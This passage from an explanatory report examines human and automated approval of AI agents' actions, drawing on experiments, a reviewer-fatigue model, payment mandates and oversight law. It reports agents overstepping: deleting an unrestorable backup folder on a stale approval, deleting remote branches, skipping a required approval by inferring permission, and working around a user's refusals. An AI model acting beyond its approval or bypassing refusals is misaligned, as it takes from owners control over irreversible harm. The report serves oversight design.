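With so many testers, the overall figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The decline during a session is less certain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and testers whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

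Even if the number of prompts caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the failure. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17%, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, and more than four in five testers would still have approved the command. Some may have formed a habit of approving requests in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

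The last possibility is a weakness of the experiment, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants ignored a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords did. Developers might likewise refuse dangerous commands more often in their own projects.

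Other features of the experiment could have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in ordinary work can look routine. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work, and could be too high or too low. Participants in Yan's experiment had only 18 actions to judge, and they refused about 60% of those that went beyond the agent's task. The smaller number of requests could explain this better result, but so could the fact that bad requests were much more common.

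Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default in Claude Code, and a poor result for human reviewers supported that change. This interest may have influenced which comparison the company chose, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The experiment compared the automated reviewer with people who had to answer routine prompts as well as the dangerous one. It did not include people who saw only a few serious requests, a comparison that would be more useful for designing approval requests.

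The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded in a blog post a day later. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also noted that the automated reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of a separate claim about attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

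That approach also reduces the number of requests. If the firm's agent cannot permanently delete files, it can give the owner a list of files to delete and never needs to ask permission to delete them itself.

### Reviewer capacity

If reviewers get worse as they answer more requests, asking about everything can let more harm through than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then declines. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a dangerous action, is:

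*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Each review beyond the reviewer's capacity, *C*, lowers reliability by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.2. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The sixtieth request is 35 past capacity, so its reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.30. From the sixty-fifth request onwards, reliability stays at 0.2, so the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

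Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen because they were hard to classify. Turan had labelled 83 as dangerous, which included anything that needed a person's approval. A program gave each action a risk score, allowed those below a threshold and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the best policy was to ask about almost everything, because Turan weighted the worst missed actions 50 times as heavily as an unnecessary request. With a reviewer who tires, it was better to ask less.

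| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Share of actions to ask about for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A dangerous action can go ahead because the software never requests approval for it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Requesting approval for more actions makes the first failure less common and the second more common.

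Suppose the firm's agent proposes 100 actions in a day, ten of them harmful and randomly placed, and the owner has a capacity of 25. If the agent asks about all 100, the owner's average reliability is about 0.56, so the owner can expect to catch five or six of the ten harmful actions.

Now suppose the software asks only about the 40 riskiest actions, which include nine of the harmful ones. The owner's average reliability rises to 0.94, so they catch about 8.5 of the nine. One harmful action goes ahead without a request, but the total that get through falls from about 4.4 to 1.5.

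The improvement depends on choosing the right 40. If the software picked them at random, they would include about four harmful actions and the owner would catch 3.8, fewer than when the agent asked about everything. In this example, asking selectively is better only if the software shows the owner at least six of the ten harmful actions.

The order of the requests also matters, because in this model an extra request makes the owner less reliable only on later requests. If the software had all 100 requests at the start of the day, it could show the riskiest 40 first, and asking about the other 60 afterwards would do no harm. But an agent usually works out its next action as it goes, so the harmless requests often come first. Planning ahead lets the software ask about more of the serious decisions first.

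Turan's results come from a simulation, so they follow from the assumed shape of the decline. Nobody has fitted the formula to data from real people reviewing agents' actions. The model also leaves out rest, even though the students in the three-week experiment became more careful after a break.

The simulated reviewer also starts by catching every harmful action, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Suppose the firm's owner catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards. Asking about all 100 actions then catches an average of 1.1 of the ten harmful ones, and asking about only the riskiest 40 catches 1.5. Asking less still helps, but on average more than eight harmful actions get through either way. A firm with reviewers like these would gain more from making requests clearer and taking dangerous tools away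 from the agent than from adjusting the number of requests.

### Choosing what to ask about

The software should keep approval requests few, rank them by how much harm each action could do and whether anyone could undo it, and group related steps into a plan where possible.

An unnecessary request takes up the reviewer's time and can also make their later decisions less reliable. In Turan's model, once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra request lowers reliability on later requests by 0.02 until reliability reaches a floor. Suppose the remaining requests that afternoon involve $5,000 of expected damage that a perfect reviewer would prevent. One more request about renaming a file then adds about 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 to the expected loss. The exact figure depends on an untested formula, but any decline in attention raises the expected loss, and a developer who counts only the owner's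 time will build an agent that asks too often.

The owner's 41 requests could have been three:

| What the agent wanted to do | Requests it sent | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Open ordinary work folders and list their contents | 22 | No request |
| Compress logs, and rename or move files | 12 | No request, but one report with a way to undo each change |
| Delete its own temporary files from five folders | 5 | One plan covering all five |
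| Email the storage provider about a discount | 1 | A separate request, because nobody can recall the email |
| Permanently delete old-backups | 1 | A separate request, because nobody can restore the ledgers |

The owner's original task or a standing permission still has to cover the 34 actions that no longer need a request, because leaving out a request doesn't give the agent permission. The report on moved files is also necessary, because an earlier move put the ledgers in old-backups.

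To rank actions by risk, someone has to decide what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Real people might agree more or less, but a single risk score can't suit every principal. The owner should be able to say, for example, that anything touching the audit is serious.

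A risk score can also be too low, in which case the owner never sees the action. The agent should therefore request approval for permanent deletions, payments and disclosures of private information whatever their score, unless the owner has knowingly given permission in advance. The score can be used to choose which other actions need approval, since mistakes there are easier to repair.

Grouping has limits too. The five deletions of temporary files belong together because an owner is unlikely to want only some of them, but the owner could reasonably approve those and reject the deletion of old-backups. Once the owner approves a plan, the software has to check each action against it and ask again if the agent departs from it.

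Holding back file changes for a single review, as YoloFS does, also reduces the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks with either YoloFS or the usual prompts, and that users had to respond less often with YoloFS. But a user who reviews 300 changes at once still has to judge all 300, so the software should summarise the routine ones.

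The few requests that remain should look different from everything else the agent sends. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), which reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, found that warnings resist habituation better if they look different from ordinary notifications or require a different response. The software could ask the owner to type the folder's name before a permanent deletion, and use that step for nothing else. Adding another "Are you sure?" button is less promising. Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks to bypass a certificate warning also made the third.

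Developers also need to limit how many requests one person receives in a sitting. No study has established the right number for agents, and the capacities of 10, 25 and 50 in the simulation are only assumptions. A developer can start with a low limit and adjust it based on whether reviewers still refuse known bad requests. When the agent reaches the limit, it should leave the remaining actions undone and offer the owner a revised plan, because a task that needs forty approvals in an afternoon probably has unclear instructions or overly narrow permissions.

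The timing of a serious request also matters. The firm's owner wants a lower storage bill by Friday, so the agent doesn't have to ask about the ledgers late on Wednesday afternoon, after forty other requests. The software can hold that request until Thursday morning and show it first.

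## How far one approval reaches

The agent reported that the office's shared drive was nearly full and asked, "Clean up?" The owner pressed "Yes", and the agent deleted some old installers and downloads. Six days later, on Wednesday, it permanently deleted old-backups without asking again and logged the earlier "Yes" as its authority.

The owner gave that answer freely and before the agent acted, so it was a sound approval for the installers, but it did not cover the ledgers.

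### Seven limits on an approval

The scope of an approval is the set of actions it permits. Seven details determine it.

| Detail | Last week's "clean up" | Wednesday's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Delete files that anyone can download again | Destroy files that nobody can restore |
| Object | Installers and downloads on the shared drive | A folder in the cloud storage account |
| Amount | 60 files | 1,240 files |
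| Purpose | Free up space on the drive | Lower the monthly bill |
| Time | That afternoon | Six days later, after the agent had moved the ledgers |
| Recipient | Nobody outside the firm | Nobody outside the firm |
| People affected | Staff who might want an installer | The owner, the auditors and a client with files in the folder |

An action has to match the approval in every respect, because an email with the right attachment can still go to the wrong person. In the case discussed here, only the recipient matches the approval.

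Nobody can list every step of a task in advance, so reading this rule too literally would make agents useless. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a human agent may also do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Likewise, an AI agent with approval to clean up the shared drive may list its files first. The approval doesn't cover deleting backups from a different account, because that wouldn't free any space on the drive.

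When the wording is ambiguous, the agent should compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If it reads "clean up" too narrowly, the owner has to answer one more question, but if it reads the phrase too broadly, the owner could lose a year of ledgers.

### A related remark mistaken for permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on a remote server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to someone else.

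Anthropic built an automated reviewer to stop actions like these. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary, because the agent could use that commentary to argue that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the reviewer let 17% through, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "Clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission to force-push, which overwrites a project's recorded history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier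 approval of one similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

In the tests, a stricter reviewer caught more overreaching actions but also blocked more harmless ones. A quick first check, which Anthropic told to lean towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Developers can limit false alarms by reading approvals strictly only when an action is hard to undo.

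### Allow-rules and "don't ask again"

Many agents let users turn one approval into a standing permission. Someone who wants to run a single Python script can choose a "don't ask again" option that also covers later Python commands. Since a Python command can run any code, this permission covers far more than the script the user had in mind.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that amount to nearly the same thing. The company doesn't make clear whether these two percentages refer to all users or only to those with rules, so either nearly half or about a quarter of users could have had such broad permissions. In the same report, 62% had either used the mode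 that turns off prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

These figures don't show how many users understood what they were permitting. Some may have been working in an isolated environment, and others may just have wanted the prompts to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or deadline pressure and that tools should not treat them as stable preferences.

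An agent can also stay within its permissions but exceed its task. One practitioner in that study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. The software enforced the access permission but not the narrower request. It should check every action against both the permission and the request.

Refusals also have a scope. Another practitioner refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusals. Unless the person specifies otherwise, software should apply a refusal more broadly than an approval. If the owner refuses a request to delete old-backups, the agent should not overwrite the files instead.

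### People who wrote their own rules

Standing permissions might work better if people wrote them deliberately before the agent started. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it. This overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

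Participants used one of three permission designs:

- Thirty-four people approved or refused every action.
- Forty-four had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.
- Thirty-five first wrote rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

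| | Asked about every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower among people with their own rules than among people asked about every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than among people with the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

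The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants who wrote rules faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into requests. Participants approved 133 of those requests, so they personally approved about 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead.

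An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, though it may look like a cautious compromise. Participants had some reason to postpone it, because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride they had asked for as well as the lounge pass. When participants had given different answers to two examples from the same category, they usually chose "ask" for that category. But the breadth of the categories does not fully explain their choices. Every action that accessed private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the task. Yet 23 of 35 people, who did not know in advance which actions would come up, chose "ask".

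Narrower rules might settle more decisions. Yan suggests specifying the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. If someone repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the software could propose a rule for that colleague, as long as the person has to confirm it.

A "never" rule also works only if the software recognises which actions it covers. The experiment fixed the category of every action in advance. When Yan simulated "never" rules with an AI classifier that sorted tools by their descriptions, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

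The people who wrote their own rules felt no less in control than the others, so developers should not treat a feeling of control as evidence of protection. But approving an action that the task didn't call for is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and allows it has permitted the purchase. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The experiment therefore measures how well people kept the assistant to its task, not how many approvals they would have regretted.

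### Comparing 66.8% with 40.3%

These two approval rates come from different sets of requests. People who were asked about everything saw all seven overreach actions. The rule-writers saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Those who chose "never" for private information would probably have refused those requests, but they weren't shown them, so the 66.8% doesn't include their answers.

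This selection cannot explain the whole gap. If the rule-writers had also been asked about the 46 actions that their rules settled automatically, and had refused every one, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, well above 40.3%. They also approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did. For example, 74% of the rule-writers who were asked let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 35% of the people who were asked about every action.

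The comparison can't show that writing rules made people less careful, because the designs also differed in how many requests people saw and when they saw them. Rule-writers may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests, but Yan did not test this.

Yan later added participants only to the group that wrote rules, which complicates the comparison. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, that group still stopped 25 points less overreach than the people who were asked about everything, so the late recruits did not produce the result. The session took about 11 minutes and put no real money or files at risk, so people might behave differently with their own accounts.

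### What an automated reviewer can decide

An automated reviewer can check an action against a limit the owner has set, such as "never send files outside the firm". It can also judge whether the owner's earlier instructions cover the action. In both cases, any permission comes from the owner. If the reviewer allows an action only because the owner would probably agree, it is making a prediction, and nobody has given permission.

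In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set one of the Claude chatbot's permissions to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from their prompt, though a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the software made the decision. Users could not stop the chatbot from skipping approval in this way without blocking the tool.

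People do let others consent for them. The firm's owner can, for example, let an office manager approve purchases of up to $50. The owner could also instruct the software to let the reviewer decide about any reversible action that costs less than $50. The permission would come from the owner's instruction, and the reviewer would only decide whether an action fell within it, so the reviewer, like the manager, could not approve a $500 purchase.

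A reviewer needs no such authority to refuse, because leaving the owner's files alone does not require the owner's consent. Anthropic's "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the user's environment, are actions the reviewer is supposed to block even when the user requests them. A user who still wants to go ahead has to switch modes or run the command personally.

Automated reviewers may also provide better oversight than people do. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. The reviewer may not have caused the whole difference, because the users and tasks may have differed between the groups and an AI model graded the harm.

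### A default that hands over the decision

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. It showed a notice in the product to users who had never chosen a permission mode and switched them automatically. Those who had chosen another mode might see a one-time question, and Anthropic left any pinned setting unchanged. Large organisations and developers using its API still had to opt in. In October, the company announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps on individual and team plans.

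Codex, by contrast, leaves automated review off unless the user turns it on. Under Anthropic's arrangement, some people delegated their approvals by not changing a setting, and the setting doesn't show whether they welcomed the change or missed the notice.

Anthropic's main argument, based partly on its study of 1,053 testers, is that the reviewer protects users better. Many users had also stopped reading prompts or turned them off, so for them the new default added a check. These are good reasons to turn on a reviewer that can block actions, but they are not evidence that a particular user authorised it to permit actions the user would otherwise have decided on.

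Manual approval was also a default, but it left each decision with the user. Software could introduce automated review more fairly by asking people on first use whether they want to approve actions themselves, use the reviewer or combine the two, with nothing preselected. Until a person has chosen, the reviewer can handle routine steps that the task already covers. The software should still require the person's own instruction for an irreversible step. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

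### Contracts that no person reviewed

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets software bind people to contracts they have not seen. Under West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they are free to refuse, if they know or have reason to know that doing it will complete the deal.

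A contract normally requires intention, and under the Act that intention comes from how people program and use the machine. If the firm's agent orders archive space from a supplier's sales software, the firm may owe the price even though the owner never saw the order. This makes sense from the side of the supplier, who can't know what the owner told the agent.

The rule settles whether a contract can exist between the firm and the supplier. It does not show that the owner approved the order. The owner may be bound to pay and still have a complaint against the agent's provider. Other contract law, including the law of mistake, still applies. The Act covers only dealings between two or more people or organisations, so it gives an agent no authority to delete the firm's own files.

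### Signed limits on purchases

Payment systems are starting to give merchants evidence of what the buyer authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets a standard for purchases by AI agents, in which the user approves an "open mandate" listing the constraints on the purchase before the agent shops. Once the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that exact checkout. A cryptographic hash, a code computed from the checkout's contents, links the two, so any change to the order breaks the link. The merchant checks the purchase against every constraint using ordinary program code rather than an AI model. If the user is present, they can approve the exact checkout directly.

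The AP2 protocol limits how far a mandate reaches. It recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. It also ties each open mandate to one agent's cryptographic key and bars the agent from using the same mandate to approve several purchases. Users consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model may operate.

For example, the owner could authorise "one year of archive storage from either of these two suppliers, for at most $40 a month, before Friday". That fixes the act, object, amount, recipient and time. Purpose is harder to express, because software needs a procedure for checking each type of constraint. If the owner learns on Thursday that the auditors will store the files themselves, the purchase no longer serves any purpose but still satisfies every constraint.

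A signed mandate is better evidence than a log entry that reads "approved by user". UCP, a related commerce protocol, describes mandates as stored "evidence of user consent" that others may check days or months later. But a signature cannot prove that the user understood the limits. The shopping agent drafts the mandate, so it could propose broader limits than the user intended. AP2 also lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, and the quality of the evidence then depends on the provider's process for obtaining consent.

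### Expiry and withdrawal

Under the *Restatement*, a human agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Last week's approval was based on the assumption that the agent was deleting replaceable files. Even a broader permission to delete old backups should have lapsed once the agent moved the ledgers into the folder.

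An expiry date limits the harm from changes that the software doesn't detect. Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance of a change that would make the owner reconsider a standing permission. If the weeks are independent, the chance that the permission still matches the owner's wishes after *n* weeks is 0.95ⁿ. That is 81% after four weeks, 51% after 13 weeks and 7% after a year. The real rate will vary, so a permission to tidy temporary files can last longer than one to make payments.

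Circumstances can change before a permission expires, so the software should also suspend the permission when it detects a relevant change, such as a new type of file in the folder, a higher price or an instruction that conflicts with an earlier one.

People also need a way to withdraw a permission early. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission. Two of those allowed changes only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. A new session did not inherit the access, but reopening an old session restored it. These tests date from May and June 2026, so the product may have changed. Broad allow-rules in Claude Code can also return. Automated review sets them aside without deleting them, so they apply again when the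 user switches to another mode.

Withdrawing consent is harder still when several agents share the work. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a second agent may carry on as if the user still consented. Data that has already been shared is also difficult to recover. In their example, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address.

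When one agent passes work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, which can make the task look more authorised than it is. Anthropic therefore has its reviewer check the task before the handoff. The first agent should also pass on the limits and expiry of the original approval, and if the user withdraws that approval, every agent working under it should stop.

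An approval should therefore cover only what it named, along with the minor steps needed to carry that out, and it should lapse when the circumstances behind it change. If the owner wants the agent to keep the shared drive tidy, the standing permission could read:

> The agent may delete installers and temporary files from the shared drive, up to 5 GB a week, to keep the drive from filling up. It may not delete anything that has no other copy. This permission ends after 30 days, or sooner if anyone saves accounting or client files in these folders. You can withdraw it at any time, which will also stop any other agent doing this work.

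This permission does not cover old-backups, so the agent has to send a new request.

### People who were never asked

Even if the agent asked again, the owner's approval would not cover every file in old-backups, because some belong to a client and the owner cannot consent for the client.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) define a user's right to delegate account access to an agent as revocable, limited in scope and no wider than the user's own rights. This suggests checking whether the owner could do the same thing by hand without asking the client. If the contract lets only the client delete those files, neither the owner nor the agent may delete them.

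An action can pass this check and still be unacceptable. Someone who sends the owner a private message expects the owner to read it, but may not expect software to summarise it and store the result. Zhang and Xu note that the account holder does not have sole control over messages, contacts and group memberships. They contrast a dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent on Amazon with one between the Chinese messaging platform WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, where other people's privacy matters much more. In Yan's experiment, participants who let the assistant read their messages could consent for only one side of each conversation.

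An agent can't get consent from everyone it affects, and it doesn't need to. The old storage company would lose a customer if the agent moved the archive, but the company has no right to prevent that. Another person's consent matters when the action would otherwise infringe their rights, for example by destroying their property or breaking a promise of confidentiality. The law sometimes permits an action without that consent, but then the permission comes from the law, not the owner's click. Jenkins and colleagues treat the position of bystanders as an open question and suggest that agents acting for several people will need ways to negotiate and obtain the group's consent.

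The approval screen should show what the owner has no authority to approve. For old-backups, it could show that 12 of the 1,240 files belong to a client and that the owner's approval will not cover them. The agent should then leave those files out of the deletion and draft a message to the client for the owner to send.

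## How to test whether approvals are real oversight

A well-designed request gives people a fair chance to catch mistakes, but the firm has to test the approvals to find out whether they do. Lawmakers have described in some detail what a human reviewer should be able to do, but they have set few standards for how much the reviewer must catch.

### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system has to be able to:

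- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

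Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, which gives companies a reason to involve a person at the end. But under the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, a decision that depends mainly on a computed score counts as automated even if a human takes the final step, according to a document from the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

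Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change it. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

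The ICO applied this standard to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to confirm each one. The same reviewer using the same screen can therefore provide real oversight of some decisions and none of others.

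EPIC, a US privacy group, objected that the ICO's guidance leaves a loophole if a human only has to press a button while the system makes the meaningful decisions. The recruitment case answers part of this objection, since the manager's click did not make those rejections count as human decisions. But someone still has to prove that the manager only glanced. In many cases, the law also lets organisations automate the decision openly instead of pretending that a human made it, provided that they inform the people affected and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

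None of these rules covers an agent that deletes a firm's own backups, because the AI Act doesn't class it as high-risk and the deletion isn't a decision about a person. These rules would matter if the owner asked the same agent to shortlist job applicants.

### When a human check makes matters worse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies can do harm. He says most research finds that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies then create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm algorithms cause. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, even though that official has no way to detect the fault. Green would require agencies to show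 evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The paper also reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests first, so a reviewer can have the power to correct a decision without wanting to use it.

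*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest a machine can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. Investigators faulted both the driver for being distracted and Uber for not making sure she kept watching the road, but prosecutors charged only the driver. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

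An agent's approval log can work the same way. If the firm loses its ledgers, the entry "approved by user" makes the owner look responsible, even if the developer wrote a request that nobody could have understood. Regulators may not accept this. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's warning that companies remain responsible for personal data when their AI acts autonomously.

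A flawed human check can still be worth adding to a better one. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated reviewer blocked 89%. If their mistakes are independent, adding the person to the automated reviewer lowers the share of dangerous commands that get through from 11% to 9.5%. If a company relies on the person alone, 86.4% get through. Green's objection is therefore strongest where the human check replaces other safeguards.

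A check may also deter carelessness. A developer who knows that customers inspect deletions has a reason to build a safer agent, but only if those customers sometimes find errors and the developer faces consequences for them. Deterrence is harder to measure than detection, so a company that relies on it should at least be able to show that its reviewers catch some errors.

### What the easy measures miss

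The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same rate, so it is more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof of oversight. The ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system. Frequent overrides may show that reviewers are alert, but they may also show that the system is bad. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm.

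Decision time is good evidence only when it is very short. The rewritten request about old-backups has 85 words, which take about 20 seconds to read, so an owner who approves it within one second has not read it. But an owner who takes five minutes may have been interrupted by a phone call. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took longer with a full log than with the consequence-oriented ledger, yet approved more unsafe requests.

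Counting clicks and keystrokes can underestimate how carefully people review, because they often stop typing to think. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it.

Comprehension questions test whether the person understood the request. "Can anyone restore these files?" is more useful than "Which folder is this?", because the owner could answer the second by copying the name on the screen. But someone can understand a request and still answer it badly. Reviewers with the ledger answered most comprehension questions correctly and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. People read more carefully if they expect a quiz, so the software should ask only after the decision, and only about a small random sample of requests.

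Reported confidence is a poor guide to whether oversight is real, since people who missed defects in finished work felt almost as sure as people who fixed them. Asking about effort may work better. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work on a scale of one to five. The average was 4.14 when they caught a hidden defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed another rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so the software should ask, "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?"

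An auditor can also use the Brier score to measure how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the person's stated probability of being right and *o* is 1 if they were right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers scored 0.210 with the plain prompt and 0.143 with the ledger. The auditor can calculate the score only for requests whose right answers they already know.

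### Combining refusals of bad and good requests

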